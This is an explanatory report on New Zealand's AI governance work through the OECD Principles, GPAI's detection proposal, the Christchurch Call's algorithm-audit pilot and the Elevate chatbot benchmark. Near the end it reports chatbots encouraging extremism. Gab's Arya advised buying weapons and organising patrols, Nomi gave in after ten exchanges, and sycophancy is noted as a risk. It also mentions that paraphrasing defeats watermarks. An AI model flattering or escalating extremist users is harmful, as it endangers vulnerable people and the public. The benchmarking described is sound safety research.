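# New Zealand's international engagement on AI governance: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Christchurch Call

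## What do the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI ask of New Zealand?

New Zealand's international engagement on AI governance is based on a few voluntary commitments it has accepted since 2019, none of them a treaty. The main ones are the OECD AI Principles, membership of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), and the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promise to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand builds no leading AI models, and it has worked mostly through forums that include larger countries and often the companies themselves.

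The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum in which 38 member countries, including New Zealand, compare policies and agree on common standards. Its Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, but its Recommendations are not binding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Recommendations as a "political commitment" and says that the governments that accept them, known as adherents, "will do their best to implement them". No court hears complaints about Recommendations, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them. Recommendations can still supply shared definitions, give the OECD a standard to measure governments against, and give ministers a ready-made framework for domestic policy. New Zealand's June 2024 Cabinet paper, MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), similarly calls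 the AI Principles "soft law" that nobody enforces but that carries "strong expectations".

Several agencies share the work. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) helps to coordinate dealings with other countries on AI. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) develops AI policy for the wider economy, the Department of Internal Affairs works with it across agencies, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet handles the national security side. The main commitments, by date, are these:

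- **May 2019:** New Zealand and France launch the Christchurch Call.
- **22 May 2019:** New Zealand accepts the OECD AI Principles along with every other OECD member.
- **15 June 2020:** New Zealand becomes a founding member of GPAI.
- **September 2022:** New Zealand and its partners announce the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a test of ways for outsiders to study recommendation algorithms.
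- **May 2024:** OECD ministers revise the AI Principles.
- **July 2024:** GPAI and the OECD combine their AI work, and New Zealand stays a member.
- **February 2026:** New Zealand endorses the Delhi Declaration at the AI Impact Summit.

### The OECD AI Principles

"The Principles" is the everyday name for the 2019 Recommendation. An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and OECD governments negotiated the text from the group's paper. The first of its two halves sets out five values-based principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, including those who only deploy or operate it. That definition matters for New Zealand, which is mainly a user of AI. A hospital or ministry that deploys an AI system bought from abroad is an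 AI actor too, so the Recommendation applies to the government both as an adherent and whenever one of its agencies uses AI.

The five principles, in their current form, are:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting natural environments.
- **Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** Fairness and privacy come under this heading too. AI actors should build in safeguards such as human oversight, and address misinformation that AI amplifies while respecting free expression.
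- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Where it is feasible and useful, they should get a plain account of what led to its output, and anyone whom the output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that risks undue harm.
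- **Accountability.** AI actors should keep data, processes and decisions traceable and manage risk at each stage of a system's life.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research and development, foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI, shape an enabling and interoperable policy environment, build skills and prepare for changes in work, and co-operate internationally. Some of the detail is fairly concrete. Governments should ensure a fair transition for workers through training and social protection, and should develop internationally comparable indicators of AI research and use. But the text sets no spending target or deadline for governments, and the phrase "as appropriate" recurs throughout. The closest provision to a legislative requirement is that governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks". A country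 can meet this with or without an AI law, but would find it harder to do so without reviewing its existing frameworks.

In November 2023, the OECD Council updated the definition of an AI system to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The revision of 3 May 2024 added language on misinformation, misuse outside a system's intended purpose, the safe shutdown of systems that behave in undesired ways, and environmental sustainability. By then, the Recommendation had 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024).

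The OECD follows up on the Recommendation through reporting. Its Digital Policy Committee, through the Working Party on AI Governance, must report to the OECD Council on how adherents are carrying it out. The next report is due within five years of the latest revision, so by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. The 2024 report concluded that adherents as a group were implementing the text and that it remained relevant. New Zealand has taken some part in the process. An earlier OECD paper, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles*, lists Kristina Kirk and the New Zealand delegation in its acknowledgements.

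### When New Zealand adhered

On 22 May 2019 the OECD (2019) announced that all 36 of its members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, had signed up to the Principles. New Zealand was one of the 36, and *Australia and NZ sign global agreement for trustworthy AI* (Wright, 2019) reported it by name in the trade press a week later. Recent government documents are unclear about the date, but the June 2024 Cabinet paper correctly tells ministers that New Zealand "has already adhered".

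A year later, MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the country "a signatory to the OECD AI Principles", and the minister's foreword said that the strategy "confirms New Zealand's adoption" of them. Both phrases are imprecise. The OECD Council adopts a Recommendation and governments adhere to it; there is no treaty to sign or ratify, although the OECD's own 2019 announcement also used "signed up to". "Confirms" is defensible if it means "reaffirms", but a reader could easily take it to mean that New Zealand joined in 2025 rather than 2019. The strategy also gives the number of countries behind the Principles as 42, which was the figure on the day they were adopted.

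New Zealand's domestic policy did change in 2024. On 26 June the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee agreed to promote the Principles, by then a five-year-old international commitment, as "a key direction of New Zealand's approach to AI", according to MBIE's minute of *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI was an attempt to organise the work of determining what the Principles meant in practice. Canada and France developed the idea during their G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019 and formally proposed it at the Biarritz summit in August 2019 (OECD, 2020). GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 15 June, names fifteen founders: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United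 States and the European Union, which was still completing its formal accession.

The founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by paying attention to research and pilot projects. Experts from industry, universities, governments and civil society would form four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Their first urgent task was to look at how AI could help with COVID-19. Two centres of expertise, in Montréal and Paris, would give the experts administrative and research support. A secretariat at the OECD in Paris would serve the governing bodies, a Council and a Steering Committee.

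The joint statement places few requirements on members. On policy, the founders promised to support the responsible development and use of AI in line with human rights and the OECD Recommendation, which New Zealand had accepted a year earlier. The statement sets no membership fee or quota of experts, and it does not require members to pass any laws. GPAI therefore added little to New Zealand's obligations. It offered a place to do work, and its value depends on who takes part and what they contribute.

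There is little public record of the government's own role in GPAI. In July 2023, Cabinet agreed that New Zealand "should explore opportunities for engaging in the development of multilateral ...", according to MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023). That wording is odd, because New Zealand had co-founded GPAI, one of the main forums, three years earlier. The Cabinet paper of June 2024 mentions "some international fora" and the need to choose among them, but doesn't name GPAI. Neither document gives how much New Zealand spent on GPAI or how many officials worked on it.

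### A proposal on detecting AI-generated content

The work of New Zealand's researchers is much more visible. Alistair Knott, a professor of artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, co-leads GPAI's project on social media governance, according to the OECD's profile *Alistair Knott*, which does not describe him as a government nominee. In 2023, members of that project proposed that any organisation building a generative AI model for public use be required to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting the model's output, then make the tool free to the public.

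Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that a dependable detector needs help from inside the generator, which only the developer can provide. Early detectors looked for telltale patterns in finished text or images, but those patterns fade as generators improve. The developer can instead have the generator place a watermark, a hidden pattern, in its output. It can also keep a private log of everything its model produces, which the detector searches for a match, like a plagiarism checker. Knott and colleagues wanted the law to require a reliable detector without naming a method, because methods date quickly. They also envisaged a single public tool that would query the detectors of all the popular generators.

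Knott and colleagues acknowledged that software that paraphrases a text can defeat a watermark. Detectors also produce false positives and false negatives, and someone has to decide how many are tolerable. Open-source models are the hardest case because anyone can copy and alter them. They suggested securing the small set of core models on which most others are based, with licences that require later versions to keep the detection support. State-backed bad actors would ignore the rule. They expected a continuing arms race and asked only that a detector be reliable against the attacks in use at the time.

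The best evidence for requiring companies by law to support detection, rather than leaving it to their choice, comes from a newspaper report that Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) discuss in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*. OpenAI had reportedly held a detector for ChatGPT's text for two years without releasing it, although it was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. One sticking point was a survey in which nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival did not. A company that moves first risks losing customers, which is a good argument for a rule that covers all companies.

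The European Union now has such a rule, in a weaker form. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a paper on how existing systems fall short of that requirement.

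The GPAI group probably helped shape the new rules in the EU and the United States, but there is no good way to say by how much. In their 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues wrote that the group's proposal, "along with some allied efforts", was influential. That is their own assessment, but some evidence supports it. They had discussed the idea with European Commission officials, and the recital that explains Article 50(2) lists logging among the possible techniques, a method they had championed when most of the attention was on watermarks. But many others were also promoting ways to identify AI-generated content. Large AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would watermark audio and images, and a separate industry coalition was building a standard for recording where content comes from. The 2023 paper said that the European Parliament's draft amendments made "some reference"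 to the proposal, but the passage it quoted required only transparency about AI-generated content and did not mention a detection tool.

Article 50(2) omits two parts of the proposal: detection as a condition of release, and the free public tool. This affects how companies comply. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, reports that Anthropic now places invisible statistical watermarks in Claude's text and that Google uses a similar technique in Gemini. Anyone can use Anthropic's scanner for provenance data in files. But the New Zealand law firm Russell McVeagh notes in *Watermarking AI content* that Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, media, researchers and educational bodies, which excludes ordinary readers in New Zealand.

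None of this is New Zealand government policy. Three of Knott's co-authors, David Eyers, Andrew Trotman and Paul Teal, also work at New Zealand universities, and the others include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. GPAI and its Montréal centre supported the project, but both the 2023 paper and the OECD's page for the group's original report, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2025), carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of GPAI or its members.

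### GPAI joins the OECD

By 2024 GPAI and the OECD were running parallel programmes on AI, with overlapping members and separate groups of experts. At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, GPAI's members announced an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name. GPAI's concept note (2024) lists lower costs and less duplication among the reasons. All OECD members and all GPAI countries would take part on an equal footing, and new members would need the consensus of existing ones. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries, made up of its own 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part.

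In the new structure, a Council of ministers and senior figures from business, unions and civil society sets direction. A Plenary meets twice a year and is the main working body, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The structure also has a Steering Group and a single expert community, which replaces the two earlier sets of experts. Japan now hosts a centre alongside those in Canada and France.

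New Zealand already belonged to both bodies, so it kept its place after the change without having to decide again to join, and its small foreign ministry presumably welcomes having fewer meetings to staff. But being a founder of GPAI now matters less, because every OECD member has the same standing in it as the countries that created it. New Zealand would be a member today even if it had not joined in 2020.

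The government's papers from the following year contain little about GPAI. MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the June Cabinet paper that sought approval for the AI strategy, includes a promise to work with international partners on global rules but does not mention GPAI. The strategy's chapter on international collaboration does not mention it either, and instead highlights the Digital Nations network and a joint research programme with Singapore.

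GPAI's Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit, with ministers from Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs (GPAI, 2026). Members welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the number of countries to 46, and the co-chairs praised the success of the merger with the OECD in their summary (GPAI, 2026). Shane Reti, New Zealand's Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, took part. His account to Cabinet, in MBIE's *Report on Overseas Travel* (2026), covers the meeting in one sentence, in which he welcomes GPAI's "ongoing work to ground AI policy in real-world experience". The report recommends that New Zealand stay active in the AI summit series but makes no recommendation about GPAI.

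## How did the Christchurch Call try to open recommendation algorithms to outside study?

The Christchurch Call is a year older than GPAI and much narrower. One of its commitments concerns the algorithms that may spread terrorist and violent extremist content. A 2022 test of ways to study these algorithms grew partly out of work by GPAI's experts.

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. On 15 May, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and French President Emmanuel Macron brought leaders and technology companies together in Paris to adopt the Call, according to MFAT's *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online adopted*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies 17 govts support Christchurch Call* lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and the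 French video site Dailymotion among the first companies to support it.

The Christchurch Call contains 25 voluntary commitments: five for governments, seven for companies and thirteen for both. Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist and violent extremist content and to consider further action, including regulation. Companies promised to try to prevent people from uploading it, deal with the particular risk of livestreaming, offer an appeals process and publish figures on what they remove. The shared commitments include research, help for smaller platforms and a rapid response after an attack.

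The companies promised to "review the operation of algorithms and other processes that may drive users towards" extremist material or amplify it, to better understand where they could intervene and to make changes where this occurs. They might also report on this, but "without compromising trade secrets". Governments and companies together promised to develop ways to steer users away from such content, using "trusted information sharing about the effects of algorithmic and other processes". Under this wording, each company reviews its own algorithms, and outsiders get no right to see the data or check the company's conclusions.

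### Why outsiders could not measure the effects

A recommender system chooses and ranks the posts or videos in each user's feed. It learns from what the user clicks on, likes, shares or ignores, and then offers more items like those the user engaged with. This creates a feedback loop, because users are reacting to items the system has already chosen for them. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) worry that the loop could lead some users to narrower and more extreme material, especially because people tend to share negative, emotional messages about political opponents. A theoretical analysis from Google DeepMind demonstrates the narrowing, but it can't establish how often this happens to real users or whether it leads any of them to become extremists.

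Researchers outside the companies have tried to find out in several ways. The examples that Knott and colleagues review point in different directions, and each method has a serious weakness:

| Method | Result of one study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare large population groups | US political polarisation rose most among over-65s, who used social media less than other age groups | Other differences between the groups could explain the result |
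| Log volunteers' web browsing | Americans who reached news through social media read somewhat more politically segregated sources | Volunteers may differ from people at risk of radicalisation |
| Query a platform's public data | YouTube's recommendations tended to lead away from extreme channels | The data described an anonymous user with no viewing history |
| Send software robots to follow recommendations | Robots on YouTube sometimes reached "alt-right" channels | Robots have little history and don't behave like people |
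| Ask volunteers to use a platform in a set way | Weakening Twitter's recommendations made no overall difference to radicalisation among young adults in East Jerusalem | Samples are small, and volunteers may not follow instructions |

To find out whether a recommender system changes people's behaviour, researchers need to give randomly chosen groups different versions of it and compare the results. Outsiders can't do this at scale, but platforms do it constantly through A/B testing. A central purpose of these tests is to find versions that keep people on the platform for longer.

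Twitter published one such comparison. When it introduced its recommender system in 2016, it kept a control group of more than 11 million users on a reverse-chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues later compared them with over 46 million users whose feeds the system ranked. The system amplified every category of political content they examined, and users with ranked feeds were often more than twice as likely to see political items. But it generally amplified far-left and far-right politicians less than moderate ones. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the radicalisation worry, although Knott and colleagues point out that averages over millions of people could hide a small minority who do move towards extremes.

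### GPAI's fact-finding study

GPAI's social media project sought evidence of the same quality on extremism. It began in 2020 with the first round of GPAI projects, according to GPAI's *Social Media Governance project*. GPAI (2021) described New Zealand as the project's initial case study. Knott co-led it with Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa.

The proposed "fact-finding study" would examine whether recommender systems affect users' attitudes towards terrorist and violent extremist content. Company staff and outside researchers would first agree on the question, method and safeguards, and register the plan so that nobody could later report only the convenient results. They would then run the study together inside the company, with the outside researchers under a non-disclosure agreement, and publish a scientific paper. They could use Twitter's existing control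 group, while at Facebook or YouTube they would compare users who had received different versions of the recommender system.

Platforms remove terrorist content as soon as they identify it, which leaves researchers little to measure. Knott and colleagues suggested using old logs, which may include material that moderators caught only later. Researchers could also measure engagement with related content, such as hate speech.

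The New Zealand government, which had worked closely with Twitter since the attacks, brokered talks between the company and the GPAI group. Twitter informally offered to run the study, but wanted to connect it to a project it had announced in January 2022 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy-enhancing technologies. These tools let someone analyse data without seeing or copying individual records.

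Other talks went more slowly. A working group at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, put the study on a list of three possible pilots. Its members asked whether users would need to give further consent, how much private data the outside researchers would see, and whether companies could adapt their testing software. The group included no company engineers who could answer the technical questions. It recommended meetings with individual companies, but as of November 2022 Knott and colleagues knew of none scheduled.

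In July 2022 the prime ministers of New Zealand and the United Kingdom promised "research pilots" on algorithms and terrorist content, and said new measures would follow at the Call's summit in September.

### The September 2022 launch

At that summit, Ardern announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a partnership between New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft. OpenMined would build the software. The project would cost about US$1.5 million over roughly nine months, according to the official announcement, which the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand reposted as *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022).

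The announcement does not break down that sum. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined, which would be about a third of the total if the pledge was also in US dollars. New Zealand helped to coordinate the work and provided money, though the announcement does not give the amount. The announcement lists support from the United States but no specific financial contribution. As Twitter's technical contribution, its machine-learning ethics team would provide a proof of concept. Trusted partners would then use OpenMined's software to replicate the results of Huszár and colleagues.

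Knott and colleagues welcomed the plan but saw no need to wait for OpenMined to finish before starting work on extremism, because Twitter had already carried out a large study without any new privacy software. They wanted talks with company engineers to go ahead alongside OpenMined's work, partly because results could inform laws that governments were then drafting.

Meta, Google and TikTok did not join this project to let outsiders study recommendation algorithms, as Rawhiti-Connell pointed out in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*. Facebook and Google had already promised to review their algorithms, since they had supported the Call since 2019. RNZ (2022) questioned whether the work could do much about extremism without the largest platforms. In Scoop's *On How The Christchurch Call Serves Big Tech* (2022), a critic suggested that the companies might be interested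 in commercial spin-offs from the research. That seems a weaker objection, because the platforms already run far larger experiments on their own users.

Then Elon Musk bought Twitter. Knott and colleagues, noting the purchase as their report went to press, wrote that it created "some uncertainty" about the Initiative. In *OpenMined*, a case study it contributed to the UK government's website, the non-profit lists only two platforms on which it deployed the software: Dailymotion and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a collaboration with Twitter but gives no results from it, and may be referring to the earlier work between Twitter and OpenMined. The change of owner is the most likely reason Twitter's planned test never appeared, though none of these sources explains what happened.

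This was a serious loss for the research because Twitter had a large control group that had never used its recommender system, and it had planned to give outsiders access to the group's data. Without that data, the pilot had a way to access company data but no ready-made experiment on the effects of recommendations.

### How the method works

OpenMined's software is called PySyft. Earlier arrangements often required researchers to travel to a secure facility or rely on an interface that the company had built for a few permitted kinds of question. PySyft lets them work remotely, in these steps:

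1. The platform installs a PySyft server on its own cloud system and loads the real data. It also supplies mock data, which has the same structure but contains no real records.
2. The researcher logs in from elsewhere and uses the mock data to write and test code.
3. The researcher submits the code, with an explanation of the question it should answer.
4. The platform's staff review the request and approve or reject it.
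5. If they approve it, PySyft runs the code on the real data, inside the platform's own system.
6. OpenDP, an open-source library that the researcher's code calls on, adds random noise to the answer.
7. The researcher receives only the noisy result.

The noise is necessary because even totals can reveal something about individuals. Someone who learns how many users watched a video, and then how many watched it leaving out one particular person, can work out whether that person did. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person. In its standard form, a calculation M satisfies the limit if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

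Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence in the data can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105. A smaller ε gives better privacy but a less accurate answer.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, as in the example code in OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft*. Sensitivity is the most that one person can change the answer, which is 1 for a simple count of people.

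Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform sets ε at 0.1 for a count. The scale of the noise is 1/0.1 = 10, and its standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14. If the true count is 10,000, an error of 14 is only about 0.14%. If the true count is 20, the same error is about 70%, and the researcher could easily get an answer of 6 or 34. Setting ε at 1 would cut the standard deviation to about 1.4 and make the small count usable, but privacy would be much weaker. The platform also has to limit the total ε across all questions, known as the privacy budget, because otherwise a researcher could ask the same question many times and average out the noise.

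This trade-off matters a great deal for research on extremism because terrorist content is rare on large platforms, and the number of users who move towards it may be very small. The method works best on large totals, so a study of radicalisation would need a larger privacy budget or a broader measure, such as engagement with hate speech.

### The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits

The first project ended on 11 November 2023, almost fourteen months after the launch. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that four researchers, three in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, analysed more than 80 million data points across the two platforms. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the technical report, which came out in 2024.

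LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data, each recording the top-ranked public post in a user's feed during one session. OpenDP says LinkedIn required differential privacy and set a privacy budget for each query. The data covered 18 industry categories, and the researchers examined how the algorithms distributed job postings across them. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, they found that LinkedIn spread content more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations.

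The Dailymotion figure means that the average video in the top tenth received 27 times as many recommendations as the average video in the rest. This does not establish that the algorithm caused the concentration. A few videos would probably attract most of the views on any large site, and there was no comparison group of users who browsed without recommendations. The contrast with LinkedIn is also hard to interpret, because a professional network and a video site offer different things for different reasons.

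The other Dailymotion audit was closer to the Call's concern with harmful content. Dailymotion supplied each video's title, tags and a measure of how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm gave extra promotion to sexually or otherwise suggestive videos, as rated by a "suggestiveness" score. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion approved the question and the code, and that the researchers found its algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

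None of these findings concerns terrorist content or radicalisation. They describe what the platforms recommended, but not whether the recommendations changed what users believed or did. GPAI's fact-finding study was meant to examine that question, but the pilot did not carry it out.

The pilot showed that outsiders can get useful answers from a platform's private data without receiving the data. In its *OpenMined* case study, the non-profit concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". Evidence from two willing companies and four researchers does not support so broad a claim. OpenMined also notes in the case study that PySyft was not yet ready for use on private data without its help. The researchers were external to the platforms, but it is less clear how independent they were of OpenMined, because Wagh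 and colleagues' 2025 paper lists all four of the technical report's authors under OpenMined.

A more basic limitation is that the platform controls the research. Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observe that companies could approve or deny every research question in OpenMined's deployments up to then. A company could therefore accept a question about suggestive videos and refuse one about extremism. The company also supplies the logs, and Beers and Toner list protection against it deleting some of them as a possible future feature. They propose legislation that would require companies to allow important research even against their wishes.

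### After the first phase

The 2022 announcement anticipated more testing in later phases, and then a system ready for many researchers to use. The technical report suggested studying more platforms, following content as it moves between them, and adding data on real-world effects. But the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still describes only the first phase, and there do not seem to be any published results from a second.

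OpenMined has since used its technology elsewhere. It began a trial with Reddit to give researchers access to data. It also worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on a way to test an AI model without either side revealing confidential information. The AI trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions in place of a confidential model and questions.

GPAI's social media project turned towards European law. *Governance and Human Rights*, a page from CEIMIA, GPAI's Montréal centre, describes plans to work with EU bodies on the audit and transparency requirements of the Digital Services Act. That law requires independent annual audits of very large platforms and search engines, including those that stayed out of the Initiative. However, *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined published audit reports and found inconsistent approaches and a lack of methods advanced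 enough to assess complex algorithms.

In March 2026, the New Zealand Parliament's Education and Workforce Committee recommended mandatory algorithm transparency and an independent regulator for online safety, according to Amnesty International's *Select Committee calls for online platform transparency and accountability* (2026).

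## What does the Christchurch Call do on AI now, and what is New Zealand's part in it?

Since July 2024 the Christchurch Call Foundation, a charity in Wellington, has supported the Christchurch Call's 2019 commitments and run its programmes. The New Zealand government no longer runs the Call. The foundation's work on AI includes Elevate, a 2026 benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to people who may be starting to move towards violent extremism.

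### How the Call left government

For the Call's first five years, its secretariat sat in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the New Zealand government paid most of the running costs. Paul Ash, a senior New Zealand official, led the secretariat. Jacinda Ardern stepped down as prime minister in January 2023 and a few months later became an unpaid special envoy for the Call, representing her successors, Chris Hipkins and then Christopher Luxon.

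In November 2023, leaders at the Call's summit in Paris agreed that New Zealand and France should build a more resilient secretariat before the Call's fifth anniversary. The two governments announced the result in May 2024 in the *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*. New Zealand taxpayers would stop paying for the Call on 30 June, and a new non-governmental organisation would take over on 1 July.

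Ardern wrote on Instagram that the secretariat had to leave government for the Call to be "a truly multi stakeholder body" (quoted in RNZ, *Christchurch Call to continue as charity*, 2024). Some critics called the change political, because Ardern's party had lost the 2023 election, and others thought the technology industry had lost interest. In *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, Wolbers (2024) concedes "some truth" in these claims but supports the move. She argues that New Zealand's taxpayers shouldn't be the only people with a stake in a global problem, and points out that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, also began as a government project.

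The dates partly support both explanations. The leaders met in Paris four weeks after the election but before Luxon took office, so the plan for a new secretariat predated his government. But the resilient secretariat they endorsed could have kept some public money, and New Zealand's funding ended completely under Luxon.

The Foundation is a charitable trust. Leaders from governments, companies and civil society still make the main decisions about the Call's direction, according to Luxon and Macron, while the Foundation coordinates and supports the work. Ash is its chief executive and Ardern is its patron, another unpaid role. New Zealand's Charities Register withholds the names of the Foundation's officers, perhaps for their safety.

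In the year to 31 March 2025 the Foundation received about NZ$3.7 million and spent about NZ$2.3 million. One known donor is the Carnegie Corporation, an American philanthropic foundation. Carnegie's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a one-year grant from December 2024 to support the launch and a two-year grant from March 2026 to expand the work. Wolbers writes that the Foundation would also rely on contributions from technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft. It isn't clear how much of the income comes from companies, which matters more now that the Foundation tests AI products.

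New Zealand and France keep their status as the Call's founders, but neither country's leader promised the Foundation public money when they announced it. New Zealand also still has obligations as a supporter, and MFAT's *Christchurch Call* describes the ministry working with the Department of Internal Affairs, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Ministry of Justice and the police to meet them.

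### Which AI companies have joined

OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call on 10 November 2023, at the Paris summit, along with the chat platform Discord and the video site Vimeo. Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) had supported the Call since 2019, so five of the largest American AI developers have signed up. By May 2024 the Call had 19 companies and 56 governments as supporters.

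The commitments date from 2019 and were written with social media in mind. Promises about uploads and livestreams don't fit a chatbot very well, because the danger comes from what the chatbot itself writes.

In 2023 the leaders were mostly worried about AI-generated propaganda. Platforms find copies of known terrorist videos and images by sharing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the files. A newly generated image has no hash on record, so it can get past this check. Tech Against Terrorism estimated that people were creating about 5,000 pieces of AI-generated terrorist content a week, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). Ardern also expected AI to help by detecting extremist material faster, and often more reliably, than human moderators, and by sparing them from looking at so much of it.

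Meta and Google sent nobody to the summit. Macron told the BBC afterwards that "they don't want to play anymore", as Witton (2023) reports in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*. Supporters did pledge US$1.3 million in money and technical help to expand the Algorithms Initiative.

The Foundation has since taken on other AI projects. With ROOST, which develops online safety tools, it plans to provide AI tools that help smaller platforms deal with terrorist content. It has also held talks with ThroughLine, a start-up that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to direct users to crisis support if they are at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. ThroughLine is considering a similar service for people at risk of violent extremism, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026).

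### The Elevate benchmark

Much safety testing on terrorism examines whether a chatbot will help someone plan an attack, make propaganda or develop a weapon. Mackenzie Rice, the Foundation's principal strategic adviser, wanted to test an earlier stage, when a person's motivation to cause harm is still developing. She told Jankowicz (2026), in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that her team had suspected a link with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with an angry user's grievance and make it worse.

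The Foundation developed Elevate with Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice write that few earlier tests used long conversations, in which safeguards can break down and sycophancy is more common, and that some looked only at whether a model would produce extremist content on request. They also wanted more specialists in extremism to check that the simulated users behaved like real people.

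The test has three stages:

1. **Scenario.** The researchers write messages like those a vulnerable person might send, based on open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can find. A panel of experts checks them. Some of its members work directly with people who are leaving violent extremism.
2. **Conversation.** A simulated user then talks with the chatbot over several turns.
3. **Evaluation.** Judges score the conversation against a set of criteria. The researchers planned to compare human judges with AI ones, but to treat the experts' scores as the standard.

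There are two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user is mainly looking for information, and the chatbot should notice when the risk is high enough to refuse or withhold part of an answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user is mainly airing a grievance, and the chatbot can keep talking but should avoid pushing the person further into an ideology.

The Foundation chose the criteria after workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and kept the areas where participants agreed most. The baseline is "avoiding ideological escalation", which rules out endorsing a user's extremist ideas or introducing such ideas unprompted. The team tested 11 chatbots. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it on that conversation.

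Other groups' tests in 2026 found serious failures both at this early stage and at the planning stage. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) covers antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and its tests include companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the conversations. Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, advised a user who feared crime by migrants to buy weapons and organise patrols. Nomi, a companion chatbot, defended feminism at first but gave in after ten exchanges. A single-question test would probably have missed Nomi's failure, which supports Elevate's use of longer conversations.

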